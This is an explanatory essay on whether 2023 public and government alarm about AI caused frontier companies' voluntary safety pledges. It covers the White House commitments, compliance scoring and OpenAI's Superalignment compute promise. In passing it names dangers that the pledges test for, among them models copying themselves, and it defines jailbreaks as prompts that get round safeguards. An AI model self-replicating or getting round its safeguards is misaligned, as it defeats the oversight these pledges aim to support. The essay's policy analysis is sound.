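# Did the 2023 surge of AI alarm cause the frontier companies' voluntary safety pledges?

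## What happened in 2023 and how a cause could be shown

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other frontier companies, whose AI models are among the most capable of the day, began to publish voluntary commitments on safety. These are public promises that no law requires and no penalty enforces. The companies promised to test models before release, to set aside computing power for safety research and, in some cases, to stop training if their safeguards fell behind.

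The companies made their pledges during the 2023 surge, the sharp rise in public, press and government attention to AI risk between the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Alarm is the obvious explanation, though some of the people who wrote the pledges had worried about AI for years before most voters thought about it, and they might have written much the same thing without the surge. The cause affects how long such pledges last, because a company that promised in response to public alarm has less reason to keep its word once people calm down.

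The main pledges of the surge and its aftermath began on 5 July 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. On 21 July seven companies gave the White House a joint set of commitments on testing, security and the labelling of AI output. In September Anthropic published the first scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a company must have in place for specified dangerous capabilities. Several companies published safety policies in the autumn because the British government had asked for them before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI published its own scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December. In May 2024, around a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write scaling policies.

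In a scaling policy, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as being able to give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, that triggers stricter safeguards. The promise attached to it is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place first. A pause promise adds that training or release will stop if Y is not ready. An escape clause lets the company set the promise aside, usually because a competitor has made no such promise.

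### The surge in order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. No frontier company announced a pause, although by 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

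At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. He warns of convincing hoaxes in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, and wants scientists to be sure they can control AI before they expand it further.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, how to evaluate their safety, and security against attackers. President Biden joined briefly and told the companies that they had a duty to make products safe before releasing them. Harris (2023) also made a mild threat in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, where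 she spoke of "advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation" and looked forward to follow-up "in the weeks to come".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he called government intervention critical and proposed licensing and testing before release. Several senators from both parties backed the idea of a new federal agency for AI at the same hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

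A one-sentence statement followed two weeks later, on 30 May. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and many other scientists, but no leader at Meta did.

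The July pledges followed. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held the Bletchley summit, where ministers from 28 countries, researchers and the heads of the main companies discussed the risks of frontier AI.

### How large the rise was

News coverage shows the clearest jump. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Its summary reports a tenfold increase, but the monthly average in its data rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. The share of articles with some language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have reached about 317. Readers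 therefore saw far more alarm in 2023 mainly because there was far more coverage of AI overall.

The tone of the alarming passages did harden. Two annotators read 200 such sentences from each period and found that the share treating AI itself as the source of danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Ryazanov and colleagues trace much of the increase to fraud, abuse and other misuse of particular applications, and some of it to warnings too vague to name any harm. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Swedish articles, where coverage of short-term risks multiplied and coverage of long-term risks grew more modestly. The press in 2023 was therefore much more worried about cheating and scams than about existential catastrophe.

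Public concern about AI also grew. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults conducted from 31 July to 6 August 2023. That is a large change in eight months for such a general question. But the second survey came after the White House commitments, so the two results cannot show that concern rose before the companies made their pledges.

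Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked 805 adults in January 2023 how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of these, 55% were very or somewhat worried, compared with 44% of 1,005 adults in April 2015. The 2023 poll took place two months before the pause letter, and without data from the years between the two polls, nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good hardly changed, from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023.

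In April YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. After critics complained that earlier questions in the survey had primed people, YouGov gave a rewritten version to 1,000 adult citizens and got 46% again. In the second survey, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than were concerned about extinction from AI, so some of the worry about AI appeared when the pollster mentioned it.

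Public pressure can explain a pledge only if voters, the press and campaigners are concerned enough that ignoring them would hurt a company or politician. Polls and article counts show the concern, but we can only guess at the consequences of ignoring it.

### Five candidate causes

Public pressure can affect a company through its reputation, even if no official gets involved. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract the best staff and the most customers, and careful work lowers the risk that an accident ruins that reputation.

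Government pressure means requests, deadlines and threats of regulation from officials, and it may or may not follow from what the public wants. It is the best documented of the five. Officials raised their concerns with four chief executives on 4 May, and eleven weeks later all four companies signed the White House commitments, together with Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection.

A third possibility is that founders and safety researchers inside the companies believed in the danger and wanted binding promises for their own reasons. Before the pause letter, OpenAI's leaders had written that independent review might become important before anyone trained future systems. The letter quoted that passage and replied that the time had come. Outsiders often discount such beliefs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* leaves company values out of its analysis, partly because companies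 may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. That is a sensible assumption about the future, but leaving values out would miss the cause in 2023 if founders' beliefs led to the pledges.

A company may also copy a rival's pledge to avoid looking careless by comparison, or because the rival has already done the drafting.

The last candidate is the wish to make regulation less likely, or milder, by promising something first. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* treated Altman's testimony as a smart manoeuvre by someone who expected rules and hoped to shape them. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta's responsible AI team, told a Senate committee in 2024 that voluntary self-regulation was "a myth". *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports Harris's view that people should be sceptical when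 chief executives ask for regulation, because he had watched the industry water down or kill bills in California.

These five can be links in one chain. Voters worry, so senators hold hearings. Officials see an opportunity and call in the chief executives, who would rather make a promise than obey a statute. A researcher at one company has wanted such a promise for years and has a draft ready, and six months later a competitor copies it. In this story, every link is a cause in the ordinary counterfactual sense. (A counterfactual is what would have happened without the supposed cause.) The company would not have used the draft without the senators' hearings, and it would have signed something vaguer if the draft had not existed.

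Causation can also run the other way, because company leaders helped raise the alarm that supposedly pushed them into pledges. The heads of three frontier companies signed the extinction statement, and their signatures were a large part of the news. The statement's press release cited a survey, covered in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), as proof of growing public sentiment. That survey had come out the day after Altman's testimony.

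### The economics of promising first

The theory of pre-emption comes from the study of pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that citizens must spend time and money to organise and lobby for a law. They treat the citizens as a potential entrant into a market and the polluting firms as the incumbents. Incumbents usually keep rivals out by making entry unprofitable. Here, the firms deter lobbying by voluntarily cleaning up enough that what citizens could still gain from a law is no longer worth the effort and expense of fighting for one.

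In an example with invented numbers, a law is worth 40 to the public and organising to get it costs 50, so nobody organises and firms need do nothing. A scare then makes organising easier and lowers its cost to 30, so a campaign would bring the public a net gain of 10. If firms volunteer restraint worth 15 to the public, a law would add only 25 more, which is less than the cost of organising, and the campaign never starts. The public gains 15 instead of the 10 it would have gained from a campaign, and the firms avoid the full law. When the scare passes and the cost of organising returns to 50, the firms no longer need to restrain themselves.

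From the company's side the sum is a matter of probabilities. Suppose regulation would cost a firm 100. In a quiet year the chance of it is 5%, an expected cost of 5. Alarm raises the chance to 30%, an expected cost of 30. A pledge that costs the firm 8 would cut the chance to 15%. It saves 15 and costs 8, so the firm is 7 better off and signs. In general a pledge pays when

(chance of regulation without the pledge − chance with it) × cost of regulation > cost of the pledge.

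If the alarm fades and the chance of regulation falls back to 5%, even a pledge that removed the threat entirely would save only 5 and still cost 8, so it would no longer be worth making. With these figures, no pledge costing 8 is worth making when the chance of regulation is below 8%, and one that halves the chance is worth making only when that chance is above 16%.

For the AI pledges, it matters whether a company pays the 8 once or every year. Publishing a document costs little after the first time, and the company may leave it on its website indefinitely. Delaying a model or running months of tests costs money each time, so a firm of this kind would drop those parts. But dropping them can also be expensive. If breaking the pledge angered officials enough to raise the chance of regulation from 5% to 15%, the breach would cost 10, and the firm would keep its word.

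The second is that a law usually falls on a whole industry. Imagine two such firms, each able to lower the chance of regulation by 7.5 points with its own pledge. Signing alone costs a firm 8 and saves it 7.5, so it doesn't sign. If both sign, each pays 8 and saves 15, but each would still prefer that only the other signed. Someone has to bring them together and make each signature depend on the other, which a government does when it invites several companies to sign on the same day. A joint pledge with officials presiding therefore fits pre-emption as well as it fits government pressure.

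Maxwell and colleagues support the theory with their finding that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation had grown. But they measure that threat by membership in conservation groups, and a strong group can affect firms in ways other than lobbying. Innes and Sam (2008) note that firms may volunteer to head off a boycott, avoid future liability, attract fewer inspections, or bring about tighter standards that "raise rivals' costs". The last motive could also apply when the head of a leading AI company asks Congress to require licences.

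Lyon, who helped develop the pre-emption theory, also offered an alternative. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that government-sponsored agreements may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has blocked anything stronger. On this account, a company signs because the agreement requires little of it, and there may be almost no threat of a law. Either explanation would account for the weak terms of the White House commitments. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* pointed out that the commitments had no measures for judging compliance, that they fell well short of bills then before Congress, and that opponents of those bills could cite them as a reason to delay.

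### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Timing | Who signs | Content | When attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Soon after peaks in coverage or concern, with no official request needed | Companies with famous products and many customers | What people fear most: fraud, jobs, privacy | Companies let the promise lapse |
| Government pressure | Just before an official deadline or event | Whichever companies officials invite | The officials' agenda | The promise holds for as long as officials keep asking |
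| Conviction inside | Drafts older than the surge; publication keeps pace with model capability | Companies whose founders or staff worried before 2022 | Catastrophic risks, in technical detail, at real cost to the company | The promise stays, unless the believers leave or change their minds |
| Imitation | After a rival's pledge, whatever the news | Close competitors for staff and customers | The rival's structure and terms | Followers weaken their pledges if the leader does |
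| Pre-emption | When a law looks likely and before it passes | Companies that a law would hurt most, preferably together | A cheaper, vaguer version of the proposed law | Costly parts go once the threat of law recedes, even if the public still worries |

Some cells of the table can already be checked against the events of 2023. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement in May, but Meta signed the White House commitments in July, so fear of extinction among a company's leaders was evidently not needed for signing them. The content of the commitments also counts against a simple explanation based on public pressure. In the Monmouth poll, 73% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy, and in Pew's summer survey, 53% thought AI did more to hurt than help privacy, but Axios noted that the July commitments included no action on privacy rights or the workforce. The public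 may have helped get the companies to negotiate without having much influence on what they signed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had carried out the commitments, and the early signatories tended to do better. This pattern is harder to interpret. The early signatories may have believed in the commitments more, but they were also the companies with the most reporters and officials watching them.

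The hardest problem is that better models could have caused both the alarm and the pledges. GPT-4 impressed the public and the people who build such systems in the same month. A safety researcher who had always meant to write rules for dangerous models would have found 2023 the natural year to do it, even if the public had not been worried. Dates alone cannot show whether a pledge came from such a researcher or from a company's wish for good press, but evidence such as drafts that predate ChatGPT or a minister's letter setting a deadline can. It also helps to ask separately whether, without the surge, a pledge would have existed at all, come out when it did, or had the same wording. For example, a government deadline may fully explain when a policy came out but hardly explain why it exists.

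What companies do after the pressure lifts ought to be the best test, since it comes closest to removing the cause and watching the result. But the test requires knowing which pressure lifted. The "more concerned" share on Pew's question was 50% in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025) and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center), which was also its level in the summer of the pledges. A company that weakened a promise in those years was therefore not responding to a drop in public concern. It may have been responding to a drop in news coverage, or to a legislature that no longer looked likely to act.

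## The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the May meeting with chief executives, seven companies gave the White House eight promises. Officials had been asking for one of them since April, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief adviser on cybersecurity, urged executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to consider watermarking at a meeting on security risks. Watermarking means building a hidden signal into AI output so that software can recognise it later. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* describes her request. Watermarking became part of the fifth commitment.

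### From request to ceremony

The White House's fact sheet for the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), summarises the weeks between. At the companies' request, the White House held another meeting, on cyber threats and how to defend against them. Biden met researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris heard from consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. Officials also consulted twenty governments about the commitments, including those of Britain, Japan, Kenya and Chile, so they must have had at least an outline to show well before the ceremony.

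Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work that produced both the commitments and the executive order that followed, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. The children's advocacy group was announcing that it had hired Reed, so it had reason to credit him generously. Aides to Biden and former President Obama told NBC News that Obama had helped lay the groundwork for companies to accept testing of their models before release, according to The Blaze, and Good Morning America reports that he contacted leaders at AI companies. These accounts come closest to explaining how anyone persuaded the companies, but their sources had an interest in crediting their own side.

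Less is known about the companies' side of the talks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the process "White House-led". *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also credits officials with writing the terms, in consultation with technology leaders. No published draft shows which clauses the companies proposed or struck out, but some gaps in the final text offer hints.

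Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies did not explain how they would decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.) Meta had released the weights of some of its most advanced models, and most of the other signatories were reluctant to do the same. The companies also did not explain how safety test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that a model helped people make weapons, report the finding, release the model anyway and arguably still have kept its commitments.

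A New York Times report from the time, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator". We would expect such rules if each signatory could veto clauses it disliked. But officials may also have chosen to leave out the hard subjects to get seven signatures quickly.

### What officials were worried about

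Some senior officials thought the companies had been reckless to put generative AI on the market, according to Axios. The White House had no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, which Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, called "a bad place to be in." Reed told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2023), that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog.

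In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) spoke of threats to democracy and the disruption of jobs, and cited social media as a warning about powerful technology without safeguards. He did not mention extinction. His concerns closely resembled those in newspapers that year, so public alarm may well have reached the companies through him.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. The companies promise to test their models for the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, control physical systems and copy themselves. Bias and discrimination come last on the list. Few voters in 2023 were worried about self-replicating models, but some AI safety researchers were. It seems likely that public concern helped bring AI to the president's attention and that specialists,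 inside or outside the companies, supplied much of the detail.

Officials chose promises over rules partly because they had little else to offer quickly. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might "feel stymied by the split Congress" and want to look busy. This is close to Lyon's account of voluntary agreements as weak tools used by governments that cannot get strong ones. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, made the weakness fairly plain in an interview with NPR, the American public radio network, when he promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments but added that "we do need legislation" (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*). NPR found no exact outline of how the White House would enforce them.

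### A bridge to an executive order

Officials described the commitments as temporary from the start. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration announced in the fact sheet that it was already preparing an executive order. Biden, with the executives beside him, promised further executive action "in the weeks ahead".

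Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results and other information with federal officials. According to Fortune (2023), the administration used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry, to turn a promise to share information into a legal duty. Most of the other commitments remained voluntary.

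The order complicates the theory that the companies signed to pre-empt regulation, because they can hardly have expected to avert an order that the president announced at their own ceremony. They might still have hoped to influence it, or to make bills in Congress seem less urgent. The New York Times gave two motives for the companies, to "forestall, or shape" new rules and to appear thoughtful about the technology. It also predicted that an order could meet more opposition from the industry than the commitments had, because experts thought the companies were already doing what they had promised.

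If those experts were right, the commitments required the companies to change almost nothing, and even a faint threat of a law would have been enough reason to sign. Their signing would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had pressured them.

### The eight promises and the models they covered

The companies promised to:

1. test models for dangerous abilities and social harms with "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and include outside experts;
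2. share information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that audio or images came from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
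7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Under a scope clause above the list, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The five commitments on testing, weights, rewards, watermarks and reports all refer to models or systems in scope, so on the day of the ceremony they covered nothing that customers could use. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the clause excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently also systems narrower than GPT-4.

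If the best released model scores 100 on some scale of general ability, the July clause lets a company whose own best model scores 60 release one that scores 70 without red-teaming it or publishing a report. It is also unclear what date "current" refers to. If it meant July 2023, the threshold stayed at GPT-4's level, and most leading models would pass it within a couple of years. If the threshold rose with each new release, those five commitments would only ever apply to a company that overtook everyone else.

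### Which promises were new

A White House official told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change what the companies did, according to FedScoop. But Seamans, an economist at New York University's business school, thought the companies were probably already doing some of what they promised.

This is most obviously true of the promise to build AI to address society's greatest challenges, since all seven companies were already telling investors and customers that AI would do great things. The research promise is so general that almost any work on bias, privacy or safety would satisfy it, and some companies were already publishing papers on the risks of their AI.

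Protecting weights was also in the companies' own interest. The commitment describes unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and a thief who copied them would have the product without paying to train it. The government also worried about China, which senior officials had warned might try to steal American models. A company that considers only its own losses may spend less on security than the country would like, so a promise to spend more could have been useful. But the companies named no standard of protection, so it was unclear from the text whether they had to spend anything extra.

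The law firm Slaughter and May observes in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would carry out red-teaming before release anyway. The testing commitment added a list of subjects to test, the use of independent experts and a promise to cover all major public releases in scope. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although self-replication was on the list. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The two companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that matched their existing practice but neglected one of the new requirements.

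Software companies had long run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security holes. The White House commitments extended the idea to unsafe behaviour by AI systems. A year later, according to Transformer, OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so loose that a programme with such exclusions "arguably complies".

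Companies were also already publishing some information about their models and withholding the rest, citing competition or safety. The reporting commitment went further by requiring them to publish the results of safety evaluations and adversarial tests. But a company could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible.

The companies had committed to sharing information, and five days after the ceremony Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety standards and research. Such a body takes longer than five days to set up, so the founders must have planned it while the commitments were still under discussion. They may have been preparing to keep a promise they knew they would make, or the White House may have written down something they already intended to do. Government support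 probably helped either way, since competing companies had reason to worry about antitrust law when they cooperated on safety, as Ee and O'Brien note.

Watermarking is the commitment most plausibly made in response to government. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* describes it as the only commitment that was not relatively easy to fulfil, and Neuberger had asked for it three months earlier. However, the companies promised it only for audio and images, not for text, which had made ChatGPT famous. Watermarking text is technically difficult, but Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether that or some political obstacle explained the omission.

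The government's demands probably changed the companies' promises more than their practices. The government clearly asked for watermarks and plausibly asked for the security measures. The other commitments mostly described what the companies were already doing, with a few additions that some of them later overlooked.

### The companies that signed later

On 12 September 2023 the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Bender had suggested in July that Nvidia and IBM might be absent from the first group because they did not talk about humanlike machines taking over. Both signed less than two months later, so they, like Meta, did not need to fear such machines in order to sign.

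For the newcomers, the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope clause to cover models more powerful than the best one the signing company has produced. The company in the earlier example, whose best model scores 60, would now have to test and report on the model that scores 70. Without this change, companies far behind GPT-4 could have signed without taking on any obligations for their own models. A smaller and cheaper model that scored 55 would be exempt under either version, however many people used it.

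Other edits softened the promises. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies would attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence recognised that different AI companies have different responsibilities. The July and September texts do not show who asked for these edits, but somebody was still bargaining over details that the first seven companies had accepted. It may have been lawyers for Salesforce, IBM and Palantir, which sell software to other organisations and have contracts with them to respect.

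Apple signed last, in July 2024, after it had announced its Apple Intelligence features. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and noted that the executive order had built on them. By then, signing had become something a large company did when it entered the market. Public concern may have affected Apple's decision, but its AI launch explains the date better than the alarm of 2023 does.

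### Whether the companies kept their word

Most assessments at the first anniversary were lukewarm. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and reporting to the public. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw good practices in the companies' own products but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

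Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI may still have kept its promise on a literal reading, because it did test the model and the commitment set no minimum testing time and no standard that a model had to meet.

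The fullest assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats and whether it has had outsiders red-team its models. They looked for evidence only in what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a specific model, they judged the company by its flagship model.

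Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The rate of disagreement is a fair measure of how vague the promises were, since both scorers had the same text.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each had 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

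| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no audio or images; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
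| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of weights | 17% | No company earned full marks, and 11 scored zero |

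The figure for weights comes from the study's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%. The two differ because the researchers recorded no evidence of weight security for Palantir in one place and gave it full marks in another. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments with either figure.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports. For weight security, a company with an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees has good reason not to describe it publicly, because those employees could read the description. Information that a company shares with the government may also be confidential. Meta's zero for weight security is therefore compatible with strong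 security, weak security or none.

The scores can also be too high. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, five months after Transformer criticised its programme for excluding problems with its models. OpenAI may have improved the programme before it was scored, but the researchers also scored generously on purpose, giving credit for steps that met a minimum standard.

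Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior, and their method could not have done so. They have no scores from before July 2023. Their automated search, which supplemented a manual one, covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. A company that was already testing its models in January gets the same point as one that started because of the White House. Every company in the study had signed, so the study had no comparison group.

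To estimate the effect of signing, a researcher would need to score the same companies in the spring of 2023 and again later, alongside similar companies that never signed. If OpenAI had gone from 50% to 83% while a comparable company outside the agreement went from 50% to 75%, signing might account for about 8 points of OpenAI's 33-point gain. Nobody has the figures for this comparison. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether they have changed anything.

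### After the executive order

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended its requirement to share test results. The voluntary commitments were the companies' own promises, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked them. By their own terms, they were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Rescinding the order left the country further from that point, so the commitments still applied after the Biden administration left office.

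Several technology companies confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). But in early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its web page tracking voluntary promises, including the pledges to share information about AI risks and to research bias. Trump had ordered federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", so it was natural to suspect that Anthropic was adjusting to the new administration.

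Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the removal was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote. Anthropic had also left its pledges against AI-generated sexual images on the page. The Biden administration had collected such pledges from companies in 2024, so Anthropic had not removed everything linked to that administration. The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic abandoned the commitments. It suggests that a company could take them down without a complaint from the government, but that a small watchdog could still get a founder to reaffirm them in public.

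Anthropic still has a page, updated in July 2026, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. It arranges the page by subject because its commitments overlap so much, and the first entry under risk assessment is its own scaling policy.

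## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, sixteen days before the White House ceremony, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment. Nobody has reported that an official asked for this promise. The team gave itself four years to find ways to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Its leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

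The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert, test whether they could trust it, and then run it on a vast scale. Leike spoke of the equivalent of millions of extra staff. This would take an enormous number of chips, so the plan depended heavily on how many the team would get.

### What the words covered

OpenAI stated the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in slightly different words. It first said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. Further down, it spread the same 20% "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The new team was OpenAI's main research bet, but the company expected many other teams to contribute.

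A reader of the first version would probably think the chips were for Sutskever and Leike's team. Leike took the broader view that summer, telling Wiblin in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that a group with more experience of large computing jobs might use much of it. But both versions limit the promise to superintelligence. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to what the company was already doing to make ChatGPT and other current models safer.

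OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", but most people missed that limit. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained that the phrase covered everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered, but not chips it ordered later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the promise sound much larger. Even Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI was giving over 20% of its computational resources to the project.

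The schedule was just as unclear, apparently even to the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023, and ran 100 chips in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth.

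| Reading of the promise | Chips in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Share of the fleet in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the whole fleet, as it grows | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the 2023 stock, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
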